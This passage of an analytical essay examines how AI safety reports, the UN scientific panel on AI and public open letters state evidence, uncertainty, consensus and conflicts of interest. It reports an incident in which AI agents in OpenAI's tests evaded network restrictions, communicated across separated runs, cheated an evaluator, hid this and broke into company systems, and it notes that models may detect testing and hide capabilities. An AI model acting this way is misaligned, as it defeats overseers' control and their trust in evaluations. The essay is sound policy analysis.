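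The finding also relied heavily on evidence that agents lose track of long tasks. The agents in the July attack worked as a group, and OpenAI was still evaluating them. Published research on agents working alone is weak evidence of what a large group might do inside a company.

A better version would give the date of the evidence, the systems it covers, the definition and the events that would reopen the question. It might read as follows, with invented confidence levels:

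"In research published before December 2025, AI agents could not work unaided long enough to escape human control in a way that would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse. We have high confidence in this finding for single agents with limited access to outside systems, but low confidence for large groups of agents and for models that companies have not released. We will review the finding by August 2026, or sooner if any agents stay outside their developer's control for 24 hours."

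The July attack lasted several days, so it would have triggered the review. The International AI Safety Report already contains the material for the condition about access, because it explains that an agent's access, its permissions and the importance of the systems it works with all affect the danger.

### Too alarming, too cautious or too technical

In the note, Seoighe complains that the report is too alarming. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the 2025 and 2026 editions, has made a related complaint about the wider debate rather than the report. In Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Kapoor described a "drastic shift" from evidence-based safety towards arguments based on speculation and existential risk. Kapoor also warned that companies would take more risks if governments explicitly disavowed safety.

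Bengio's note in the interim edition says that a balanced discussion was "especially important to me", though it does not mention Seoighe. The 2025 edition added a sentence that Seoighe might have welcomed, saying that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, in most applications. The 2026 section on loss of control includes both the possibility of extinction and the view that it is implausible. The charge of alarmism therefore describes the report's claims poorly, though listing severe harms without probabilities can still frighten people.

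A stronger criticism is that the report was too cautious about raising the alarm over loss of control. It says current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but the same paragraph warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If tests can miss a capability, the evidence supports only a narrower claim, such as "current systems have not shown these capabilities in tests". That wording would have been no more alarming, and it would have stayed accurate even if someone later found that those systems had the capabilities.

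*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls the main conclusions of the January 2025 edition comprehensive and informative, but objects that the chapter on reducing risk concentrates on technical methods. It draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations in it. From this point of view, a reliable AI model is not necessarily safe. For example, a model that reads X-rays accurately could still harm patients if a hospital used it to replace the staff who notice when a scan belongs to the wrong person.

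Seoighe had also asked for more than technical remedies. The 2026 edition moved in that direction, though not necessarily because of these criticisms. It renamed the chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" to "Risk management", and the chapter now covers institutional problems and ways to make society more resilient, such as strengthening critical infrastructure. The report could go further without breaking its rule against recommending policies, since the IPCC compares policies under a similar rule.

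## How the UN scientific panel on AI handled these choices

Yoshua Bengio has the final say over the International AI Safety Report, but on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI he is one of 40 members and shares the chair with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and voted in February 2026 to appoint its members, over the opposition of the United States. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They serve in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their governments or employers.

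The panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. A UN office coordinates its secretariat, but the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Governments cannot edit them the way they edit the IPCC's summaries. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and a short brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident on 21 September.

### "Broad consensus" and "balanced"

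The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its preliminary report's disclaimer that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". This approach stops one member from blocking a finding, and it probably helped 40 people who had never worked together to write the report in about six weeks. But a minister who reads that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" can't tell whether all 40 members accept that or only 25. A footnote recording each objection would show how many disagreed.

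Ressa described the agreement differently at the launch, telling reporters that the report was "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, according to a United Nations transcript. The disclaimer does not support the claim that everyone agreed on everything. If negotiation did remove contested findings, the panel left out some of the disagreements that its mandate required it to document. Readers also cannot assume that the real danger is greater than the panel suggested, since negotiators can remove reassuring claims as well as alarming ones.

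The panel defines "balanced" as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This definition sensibly avoids promising equal space to benefits and risks. But "undue" needs a standard, and the panel doesn't say whether it was more worried about raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Its web page for the *Preliminary Report* gives a "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. A balanced report can have a central warning if the evidence supports it, but readers need to know how much evidence the members required before giving one.

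### Four places where the panel reports disagreement

By a fairly strict count, the panel describes conflicting evidence or views in four places in the report's 36 pages of main text. Three concern jobs, economic growth, and deepfakes in elections, and the fourth is a closing list of gaps in the evidence. The panel does not say in any of them how its own members were divided.

The panel handles economic growth best. It reports one estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and a scenario in which AI automates everything, output rises roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also cites a large survey in which the median forecast was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to US productivity by 2030, or up to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. The panel explains in a footnote that most of the disagreement was between experts considering the same scenario for AI progress.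 They disagreed about how the economy would respond, so a government can see what to study.

Bengio gave reporters the opposite explanation, saying that economists reach different conclusions typically because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go". Each explanation may be true of a different group of economists, but a finance ministry deciding what research to fund would have to choose between them.

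On jobs, the panel cites a US study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and contrasts it with Danish data showing almost no effect. It calls this evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But the panel gives the US figure for young workers in exposed jobs and doesn't give an age group for the Danish one, so the results may also differ because the studies measured different people. The panel is more careful in its list of gaps, where it says research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about the labour market.

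The panel treats elections inconsistently. In an early chapter, it writes that there are "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". Fifteen pages later, in a box about such cases, it says that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent examples and others contest this. A reader who saw only the first passage would think the disputed claim was established.

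The panel reports no disagreement about loss of control, although it cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which describes experts who consider the worst scenarios implausible. It also writes that AI is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems", without saying how likely that is. At the launch, Bengio was more cautious and explained more of the disagreement among researchers than the report does. Bengio said that some think progress has plateaued, though there is no evidence of this, and that others expect it to continue exponentially. Bengio called rapid self-improvement "just one plausible scenario".

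The executive summary contains a different kind of error. In the chapter on economics, the panel writes that "roughly 60%" of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary changes this to "over 60% of jobs", changes the date to 1945 and omits that the figure is for the United States. The mistake is small, but many ministers will read only the summary.

### Testing the promise not to prescribe

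The panel promises to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". To test this, the table shows, for five of the panel's sentences, whether a government could accept the evidence and still reject the sentence.

| The panel's wording | What it asks for | Does it keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's full benefits require "good governance" | Almost nothing specific | Yes, because hardly anyone could object |
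| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | New laws or penalties | No, because a government might prefer voluntary standards or public research |
| "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture" | Rules on how platforms and AI systems target and persuade people | No, because it ranks one policy above all others |
| Banning generative AI for all minors "would conflict with" useful applications in education and health | Nothing, though it counts against a ban | Yes, but a fair comparison would add the harm a ban might prevent |
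| A UN-based platform is "one promising option" for international dialogue | A permanent forum at the UN | Mostly, because it leaves the choice open and lists other venues |

The last sentence deserves extra scrutiny because a UN panel is praising a role for the UN. The panel also writes that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help". Both ideas may be good, but readers should know that the UN, which supports the panel, would gain from them.

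The panel keeps its promise much better in a table on open and closed AI models. The table compares four kinds of release by how much control outsiders get and how well the developer can prevent misuse. Companies that keep a model private can do the most to prevent misuse, though the panel calls their current efforts insufficient. Companies that let anyone download a model give users more control but can do almost nothing once someone adapts it for a crime. A government that values national independence and one that mainly fears misuse could both use the table and reach different decisions.

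### What officials said at the launch

Reporters repeatedly asked the co-chairs for recommendations. A journalist from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine AI models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. Governments would discuss policy separately at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva the following week.

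This is a good reason for the panel not to choose a policy, but the panel could still have compared an international testing body with national ones. Ressa said the panel provides "the evidence and the options", which would allow such a comparison. Facts and preferences are also harder to separate than Bengio suggested, since calling a policy shift "the most urgent" involves both.

Ressa called that sentence the report's "strongest directional claim" and told reporters that "you regulate the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself", which is a policy recommendation. Ressa described having been a target of disinformation, which gives Ressa both first-hand knowledge of the problem and a strong personal view of it. Ressa handled another answer better, saying that a remark about taking the issue to the public was "me speaking not as a panel chair".

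UN officials also spoke more forcefully than the panel had written. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres introduced "do not wait" as "my message to governments" and then left the co-chairs to present the findings, which separated his opinion from theirs reasonably well. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy who coordinates the secretariat, made a bolder claim in the United Nations press release.

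| Subject | In the report | At the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "no member is expected to endorse every single point" | "the minimum we all agree on" (Ressa) |
| Pace of AI progress | "potentially accelerating" | "It is accelerating" (Ressa) |
| State of the evidence | A snapshot that needs "a commitment to revision" | "independently verified, and impossible to set aside" (Gill) |
| Time to act | The window for coordination "remains open" | "do not wait" (Guterres) |

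"Independently verified" is an especially odd description, because the panel complains that nobody outside the AI companies verifies the limits they set for dangerous models. News coverage then added claims of its own. Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, a UN News article subtitled "Why the world needs to act now", wrote that the window for governance might not stay open for long. The panel's own sentence about the window doesn't include that warning. The panel also wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, in The Times of Israel, turned this into the much more alarming claim that there are no guarantees against "catastrophic harm".

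### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The panel had planned briefs on subjects such as the environment and child safety, but its first brief covered an event that happened partly after the preliminary report came out. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and noted that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

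The panel describes the incident, on its page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, as a warning of "one possible route" to losing control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with human intentions. The brief separates what the agents did from what more capable agents might do later. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it warns that stopping these agents does not prove that humans will keep control of more capable ones.

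Both halves of that position are sound. To use invented figures, suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that current safeguards would fail against more capable agents. A company would probably stop an early incident either way, perhaps 99% of the time if the safeguards would hold against more capable agents and 90% of the time if they would not. Learning that OpenAI's agents were stopped should then lower the official's estimate only to about 9.2%. One incident in one company's tests also can't show how often such incidents will happen or how bad they will get.

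The brief also reports disagreement among experts, which the preliminary report left out. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the brief as saying that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as "highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate is available. A minister whose threshold for action is a 5% risk still has no figure to compare with that threshold. The panel could have printed the range of published estimates and explained why it thought none was reliable.

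The brief defines loss of control broadly, to cover any autonomous system that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop". By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control for a time, so the word "severe" has to distinguish the July attack from a catastrophe. The panel should say how much damage, or how long an escape, would count as severe.

In the brief, the panel reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible responses, and presents them as options rather than recommendations. It published the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders could read it during the General Assembly. The panel keeps earlier versions on the same page, which lets readers check what it changes.

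### "Unravelling"

The press release is much more dramatic than the brief. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first says the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". It then raises a graver concern, that training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. The panel says this "leaves open" whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The next sentence reads, "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling."

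That sentence answers a question that the one before it leaves open, so it isn't a simplification. The brief, in a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, says that neither alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) nor technical controls are "known to work perfectly". It therefore describes several layers of protection as warranted, in case one fails. An engineer can believe that every safeguard has flaws without believing that safeguarding as a whole is failing.

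Journalists chose the stronger wording. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) attributes the claim to the panel in its headline. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a repost from UN News, says the panel "called" for changes to AI safeguards. The panel had said it was not making recommendations, but its press release quoted one member, the AI safety researcher Qinghua Lu, saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards". Readers could easily mistake one member's opinion for the position of all 40.

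At an event in New York on the same day, panel members asked for calmer language. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, saying "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa said people tend to describe AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much. Bengio wanted to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate". A press release that made this distinction would have read, "We do not know whether current safeguards will work against more capable agents."

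### Blaming the model or the company

Tucker and colleagues criticise the brief for treating the incident mainly as a failure of the AI model rather than of the company that built and tested it. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had set them up to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result of giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing few rules. They also ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief, since the choice suggests that AI agents are a new kind of danger rather than another case of poor security.

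The brief usefully explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Yet it says that some agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group. "Willingly" describes a motive, and the evidence for it is text the agents produced. "The agents continued although they could lose their reward" would report the same behaviour without the motive.

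The complaint that the brief hides the company's responsibility is weaker. According to the passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, the behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The two explanations are also compatible, because a company can be careless about security and also train agents that pursue the wrong goals. A government may need to deal with both problems, since the next agents might find another way out if only the security were fixed, and a criminal could still exploit the weak network if only the training were.

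Tucker and colleagues would rely more on legal liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause. They say this is reason enough to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe. For an incident like the one in July, they are probably right. The brief also discusses liability, but notes that courts may struggle to establish what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one company to cover. If a company could pay at most $50 billion, for example, it would have no more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $50 billion one. The case for rules that apply before an accident therefore depends partly on how likely such disasters are, a question Tucker and colleagues hoped to avoid.

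### The panel's donors

Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The alleged ties are to the companies' funders, not to the companies themselves, but they matter because the panel had just published an assessment of OpenAI's conduct.

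The panel disclosed that it had donors. The contents page of the July report lists a section called "Donors and Panel Secretariat" on page 58, after the references. Few readers will get that far. The list of members at the front gives their countries but not their employers. It lists only France for Barral, one of the authors, so a reader would not learn there that Barral works for a competitor of OpenAI.

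Under the panel's rules, members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the report's content, and the secretariat does not direct their scientific work. These rules protect the panel from governments and UN officials, but they don't show whether donors had any influence.

Readers also can't tell from the funding which way the findings might be biased. An investor in AI companies might want the panel to play down the danger to discourage regulation. But Tucker and colleagues argue that startling stories about AI agents help the companies by making their models seem more powerful. If so, an investor might welcome a dramatic brief. In October, Tucker and colleagues also listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their four main concerns.

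The panel could answer much of this by publishing how much each donor gave, what the money paid for and whether any donor saw a draft. It should put this information at the front of each publication, beside the members' names and employers. Members with a financial interest in a company or a competitor should not vote on a brief about that company, though they could still answer technical questions.

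## How public expert statements on AI risk handled these choices

Signatories of an open letter have no mandate to document disagreement and have not promised to avoid recommendations. Most openly act as what Pielke calls issue advocates. They still choose what to claim, how precisely to claim it and what to disclose about themselves, and hundreds of people have to accept the same wording.

### Six statements

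In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a single sentence saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war.

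In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on limits that would "prevent unacceptable AI risks". The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm* gives two examples of such limits: AI should never impersonate a human being or copy itself. A month later, the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks.

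In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. In October, after the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, which asks developers to "immediately adopt high-assurance containment systems".

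| Statement | Factual claim | Value claim | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | AI labs are in an "out-of-control race" | The larger a system's possible effects, the surer people should be that it is safe | A pause of at least six months |
| Extinction statement | AI could cause human extinction | Preventing this deserves priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | None |
| Red lines | Some AI systems have already behaved deceptively, and control will get harder | Some AI risks are unacceptable | An international agreement by the end of 2026 |
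| Superintelligence | Companies aim to build it within ten years | Nobody should build it without scientific consensus on safety and public support | A ban until both exist |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated research could outrun human control | The world should have the option to slow down | US support for an international effort to make that possible |
| Cybersecurity letter | Escapes will continue and do more damage unless practices change | Containment should come before internet access | Isolation by default, an international body and compulsory incident reports |

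The statements also differ in how much evidence they offer and in who signed them.

| Statement | Evidence in the text | Signatories | Interests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Research and the companies' own words | Researchers, executives and later many members of the public | Job titles |
| Extinction statement | None | Hundreds of scientists and public figures, including the heads of three leading AI companies | Job titles |
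| Red lines | General references to past behaviour and expert warnings | More than 300 prominent figures | Job titles |
| Superintelligence | The companies' stated goals | More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates | Job titles |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | What the companies believe about their own progress | More than 1,300 company employees | Employers |
| Cybersecurity letter | Incidents that companies disclosed | 420 scientists from 34 countries | Universities |

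Readers can't tell from a job title whether a signatory owns shares, receives grants or does consulting work, and titles go out of date. Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as a professor and *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice president at Meta.

The pause letter comes closest to explaining its standard of proof. Its signatories wanted people to be confident that a system's effects will be positive before anyone develops it, and they wrote that this confidence should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Rudner makes the same point about toxic drugs and belt buckles. The signatories did not say how much confidence would be enough. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers clarified that they did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products. They added that their answers did not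 necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so readers can't tell how many signatories had meant something broader.

The superintelligence statement has a similar gap, because it doesn't define the "broad scientific consensus" that would lift the ban. It's unclear, for example, whether continued objections from 20% of researchers would keep the ban in place. A signatory writing in Asia Times describes the text as a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban", but someone who expects researchers to solve the safety problem in five years could sign it as a call for a long pause.

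### Why so many people could sign 22 words

The extinction statement gives no probability or date and proposes no policy. Some experts had not backed the pause letter because they thought it exaggerated the danger, while others accepted the danger but disliked the remedy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told The New York Times that the centre had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message.

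According to its preamble, the statement was also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, meaning that everyone would know this and know that the others knew it. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. If hundreds of respected colleagues have signed, the researcher can speak up, knowing that those colleagues are also aware of the signatures. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, their announcement on the forum LessWrong, the organisers said they hoped to bring the subject further into the range of acceptable debate.

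The organisers needed signatures more than arguments for that purpose, and each additional claim would have reduced the number of people willing to sign. Suppose 700 experts accept the 22-word statement. If 60% of them would also accept "within 30 years", half of those would accept "with a probability of at least 10%", and 40% of that half would accept "so governments should ban it", the full version would get 84 signatures.

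These three invented experts could all sign without changing their minds about anything:

| | Chance of extinction this century | When it might happen | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | After 2080 | More research grants |
| Expert B | 10% | In the 2040s | Licences for large models |
| Expert C | 60% | Before 2035 | An immediate halt |

Expert A's estimate of 0.1% implies eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The World Health Organization put the toll of COVID-19 at about 15 million in its first two years, so Expert A has reason to sign a statement that ranks the danger alongside pandemics. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, and an expert with that estimate would probably refuse to sign unless they also gave great weight to the generations who would never be born. The signatures therefore show that these people do not consider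 the risk negligible. They do not help a minister with a 5% threshold, because A's and C's estimates are on opposite sides of it.

The organisers then made the claim sound stronger. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had compared priorities. Two dangers can deserve similar priority even if one is a hundred times as likely, for example because the other has had much less attention, so Expert A could honestly sign the statement and reject the headline.

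*Pacing the Frontier* uses vagueness in much the same way. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the statement's language "notably careful and slightly vague", and quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". Yet one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented on the statement's website that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Another, John Schulman, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The site published 76 such comments, all made in a personal capacity. They show how far apart the signatories are, which the joint text does not show. The extinction statement could have shown its signatories' differences in the same way if each had been invited to add a probability and a date.

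The cybersecurity letter widened agreement in another way. Some experts blame the summer's incidents on AI systems with the wrong goals, and others blame careless security. The letter gives both explanations and asks for work on both problems. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft it, said the drafters had first talked to people across the AI and security communities (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Covering both explanations takes three paragraphs instead of one sentence, but readers learn what the disagreement is about. The letter is less careful about the future, stating that without immediate changes, later incidents "will be far more damaging", without qualifying the claim or giving a date.

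### What a list of signatures can prove

A signature count doesn't show what share of experts agree with a statement, because it leaves out how many could have signed and how many disagreed. If 21,000 scientists were qualified to sign the cybersecurity letter, 420 signatures would show that at least 2% of them agreed with it. The other 98% might have disagreed, been too busy or never heard of it. A count can also grow without anyone changing their mind, because people can keep signing for as long as the page stays open. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures when it appeared, and the Future of Life Institute later reported more than 1,300.

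People also decide for themselves whether to sign, and organisers choose whom to approach. The Center for AI Safety stressed that philosophers, economists and climate scientists had signed alongside AI experts. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the concern as one that only computer scientists share, but a climate scientist has no special knowledge of whether an AI system will escape control.

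In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described its coalition as "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures cannot establish that as a scientific finding, however many scientists sign, because which problems matter most depends partly on values. Hendrycks gave Vincent a more modest reason in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The list serves that purpose. Before May 2023, a minister could believe that no serious AI researcher worried about extinction. The names of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are enough to disprove this, so the list doesn't need to be a representative sample.

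A survey shows what the field thinks better than a petition does, because it also counts people who disagree. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. People who are worried may still be more likely to answer such questions, but a government that wants to know whether researchers support a slowdown should start with this figure rather than the number of signatures on a petition.

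The superintelligence statement's organisers commissioned a poll of the public rather than experts. In it, 64% agreed with their demand and 5% favoured the status quo. This is useful evidence for the "strong public buy-in" half of the statement, but not evidence about safety.

### When company leaders sign

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement while running companies that were building the technology it warns about. The statement's website lists Hassabis and Amodei as "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures". It gives their companies beside their names, so readers can at least see that they have an interest in the technology.

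It is harder to say in which direction that interest biases a statement. A warning that AI could end humanity might lead to costly regulation, but it also makes a company's products sound extraordinarily powerful, and a large company may find the resulting rules easier to meet than a small competitor would. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* notes that some critics consider such warnings exaggerated or strategic.

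One way to test the suspicion is to look at what the leaders would not sign. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the heads of all the major AI companies supported the extinction statement, which asks for no restrictions. Few company leaders signed the pause letter, though Elon Musk did, and as of October 2025 none had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. (Musk had an interest too. He incorporated xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, in the month the pause letter came out, and the letter listed him as head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter.)

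The pattern continued in 2026, when Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it themselves, so it now has the support of companies as well as worried staff.

The signatories fairly answer in the statement itself that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. An executive can therefore sincerely want a collective slowdown and refuse an individual one. But the pause letter was addressed to all AI labs, and a ban would bind every company, so competitive pressure doesn't fully explain why most of these leaders signed neither. They may think that a pause or a ban is bad policy. Still, a signature is better evidence of belief when signing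 could harm the signatory. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the superintelligence statement, and their signatures are stronger evidence of sincerity than those of two chief executives on a sentence that restricts nobody.

### Critics who reject the emphasis on extinction

Some researchers object to the subject of these letters more than to their wording. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors published a reply to the pause letter, which had cited their well-known paper on the dangers of language models. They argued that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing discrimination. They wanted regulation that forces companies to disclose how they build their systems and holds them accountable for the results. An organiser cannot satisfy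 these critics by adding a probability, because they dispute which harms a letter should emphasise. Drafters make the same value choice when they select chapters for a report.

Hendrycks responded to critics of the extinction statement by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. The experiments on readers' worries support this claim, at least for individuals.

Yann LeCun did not sign the extinction statement or the cybersecurity letter. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) reports that LeCun blames the recent incidents on engineering failures rather than existential risk. The cybersecurity letter includes that explanation and calls for better engineering, so including a critic's view does not guarantee that the critic will sign. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, objected to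 the proposed remedy, saying the EU's AI Act was already sufficient.

The debate has also moved towards claims that are more specific and less restrained than the 22-word statement of 2023, but no better supported. In September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News, the former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon said AI developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called such warnings irresponsible and put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at 0%, as Chen (2026) reports in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*. Researchers could check Coxon's claim about what developers believe by surveying a representative sample of them. No evidence could justify Huang's 0%, and his company sells the chips that AI developers need.

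### What a signed policy article adds

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* appeared in the journal Science on 20 May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. Its 25 authors include Bengio, Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper covers much the same dangers as the open letters, but it explains how AI systems might come to pursue unwanted goals and why present tests could miss this. It also estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety.

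They then make recommendations that a reader can dispute one at a time. They say companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Developers of the most advanced systems should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as developers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Governments should prepare strict rules that take effect automatically if AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. This last proposal resembles a conditional recommendation, because someone who expects slow progress can support it as readily as someone who expects fast progress.

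A finance minister might accept the case for safety research and still ask why its share should be a third and not a tenth. The figure is a value choice, since it is not derived from evidence, but the minister can at least argue with it. Nobody can dispute the extinction statement in this way, since it contains no reasons.

The trade-off is fewer names, and none of the 25 headed a leading AI company. The article is also still advocacy, as the University of Oxford's (2024) press release shows. There the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author, calls the article a consensus paper and complains that there are "more regulations on sandwich shops" than on AI companies. The consensus is among 25 people who agreed to write together. A government should read the article as a well-argued case for one programme and look elsewhere for the objections.

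### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Bengio was that article's first author and signed all six statements except the one for company employees. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. In the autumn of 2026, he moved between these roles within days.

| Date | What Bengio did |
|---|---|
| 16 September | Told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI |
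| 21 September | As the panel published its brief, called for "a global rational discussion", including about the uncertainty |
| 23 September | Told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" |
| 13 October | Signed the letter calling for an international body on AI containment |

The first comes from The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and the third comes from Bengio's own text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*.

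A sceptical minister could reasonably say that this compromises the reports. The panel's brief describes one possible route to losing control, but five days earlier its co-chair had told journalists that humanity was already losing control. The minister may wonder whether the brief gives the panel's honest judgment or a diplomatic version of Bengio's. Opponents of regulation can also dismiss both reports by pointing to the chair's signature on a call for a ban. The objection is more serious for the International AI Safety Report, where Bengio decides the final wording, than for the UN panel, where he is one of 40 members.

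Bengio also has an institutional interest. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI, and the governments of Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million. If governments decide they cannot trust today's AI agents, they will have more reason to fund LawZero. This doesn't show that he is wrong about the agents, but a report he chairs should disclose the interest on the page that gives his name.

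In Bengio's defence, his views are public, so readers have a reason to check the passages on loss of control with special care. A chair who held the same opinions privately would have the same influence over the text, but readers wouldn't know to check. Bengio would also be hard to replace, because many of the most eminent AI researchers have signed at least one of these letters. People who think the risk is small have signed far fewer, so a rule against signatories would remove experts mainly from one side and could leave a panel less balanced.

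Bengio and the two bodies have kept the roles apart in several ways. The note on o3 was signed, the UN co-chairs issued their personal message separately, and Bengio published the Security Council speech on his own website. At the panel's launch in July, he defended its silence on whether an international body should examine AI models before release. Three months later he signed a letter calling for an international body with a different job, setting containment standards and recording failures. The separation arguably worked, since the demand appeared in a letter and not in the report, but few newspaper readers probably noticed which role he was speaking in.

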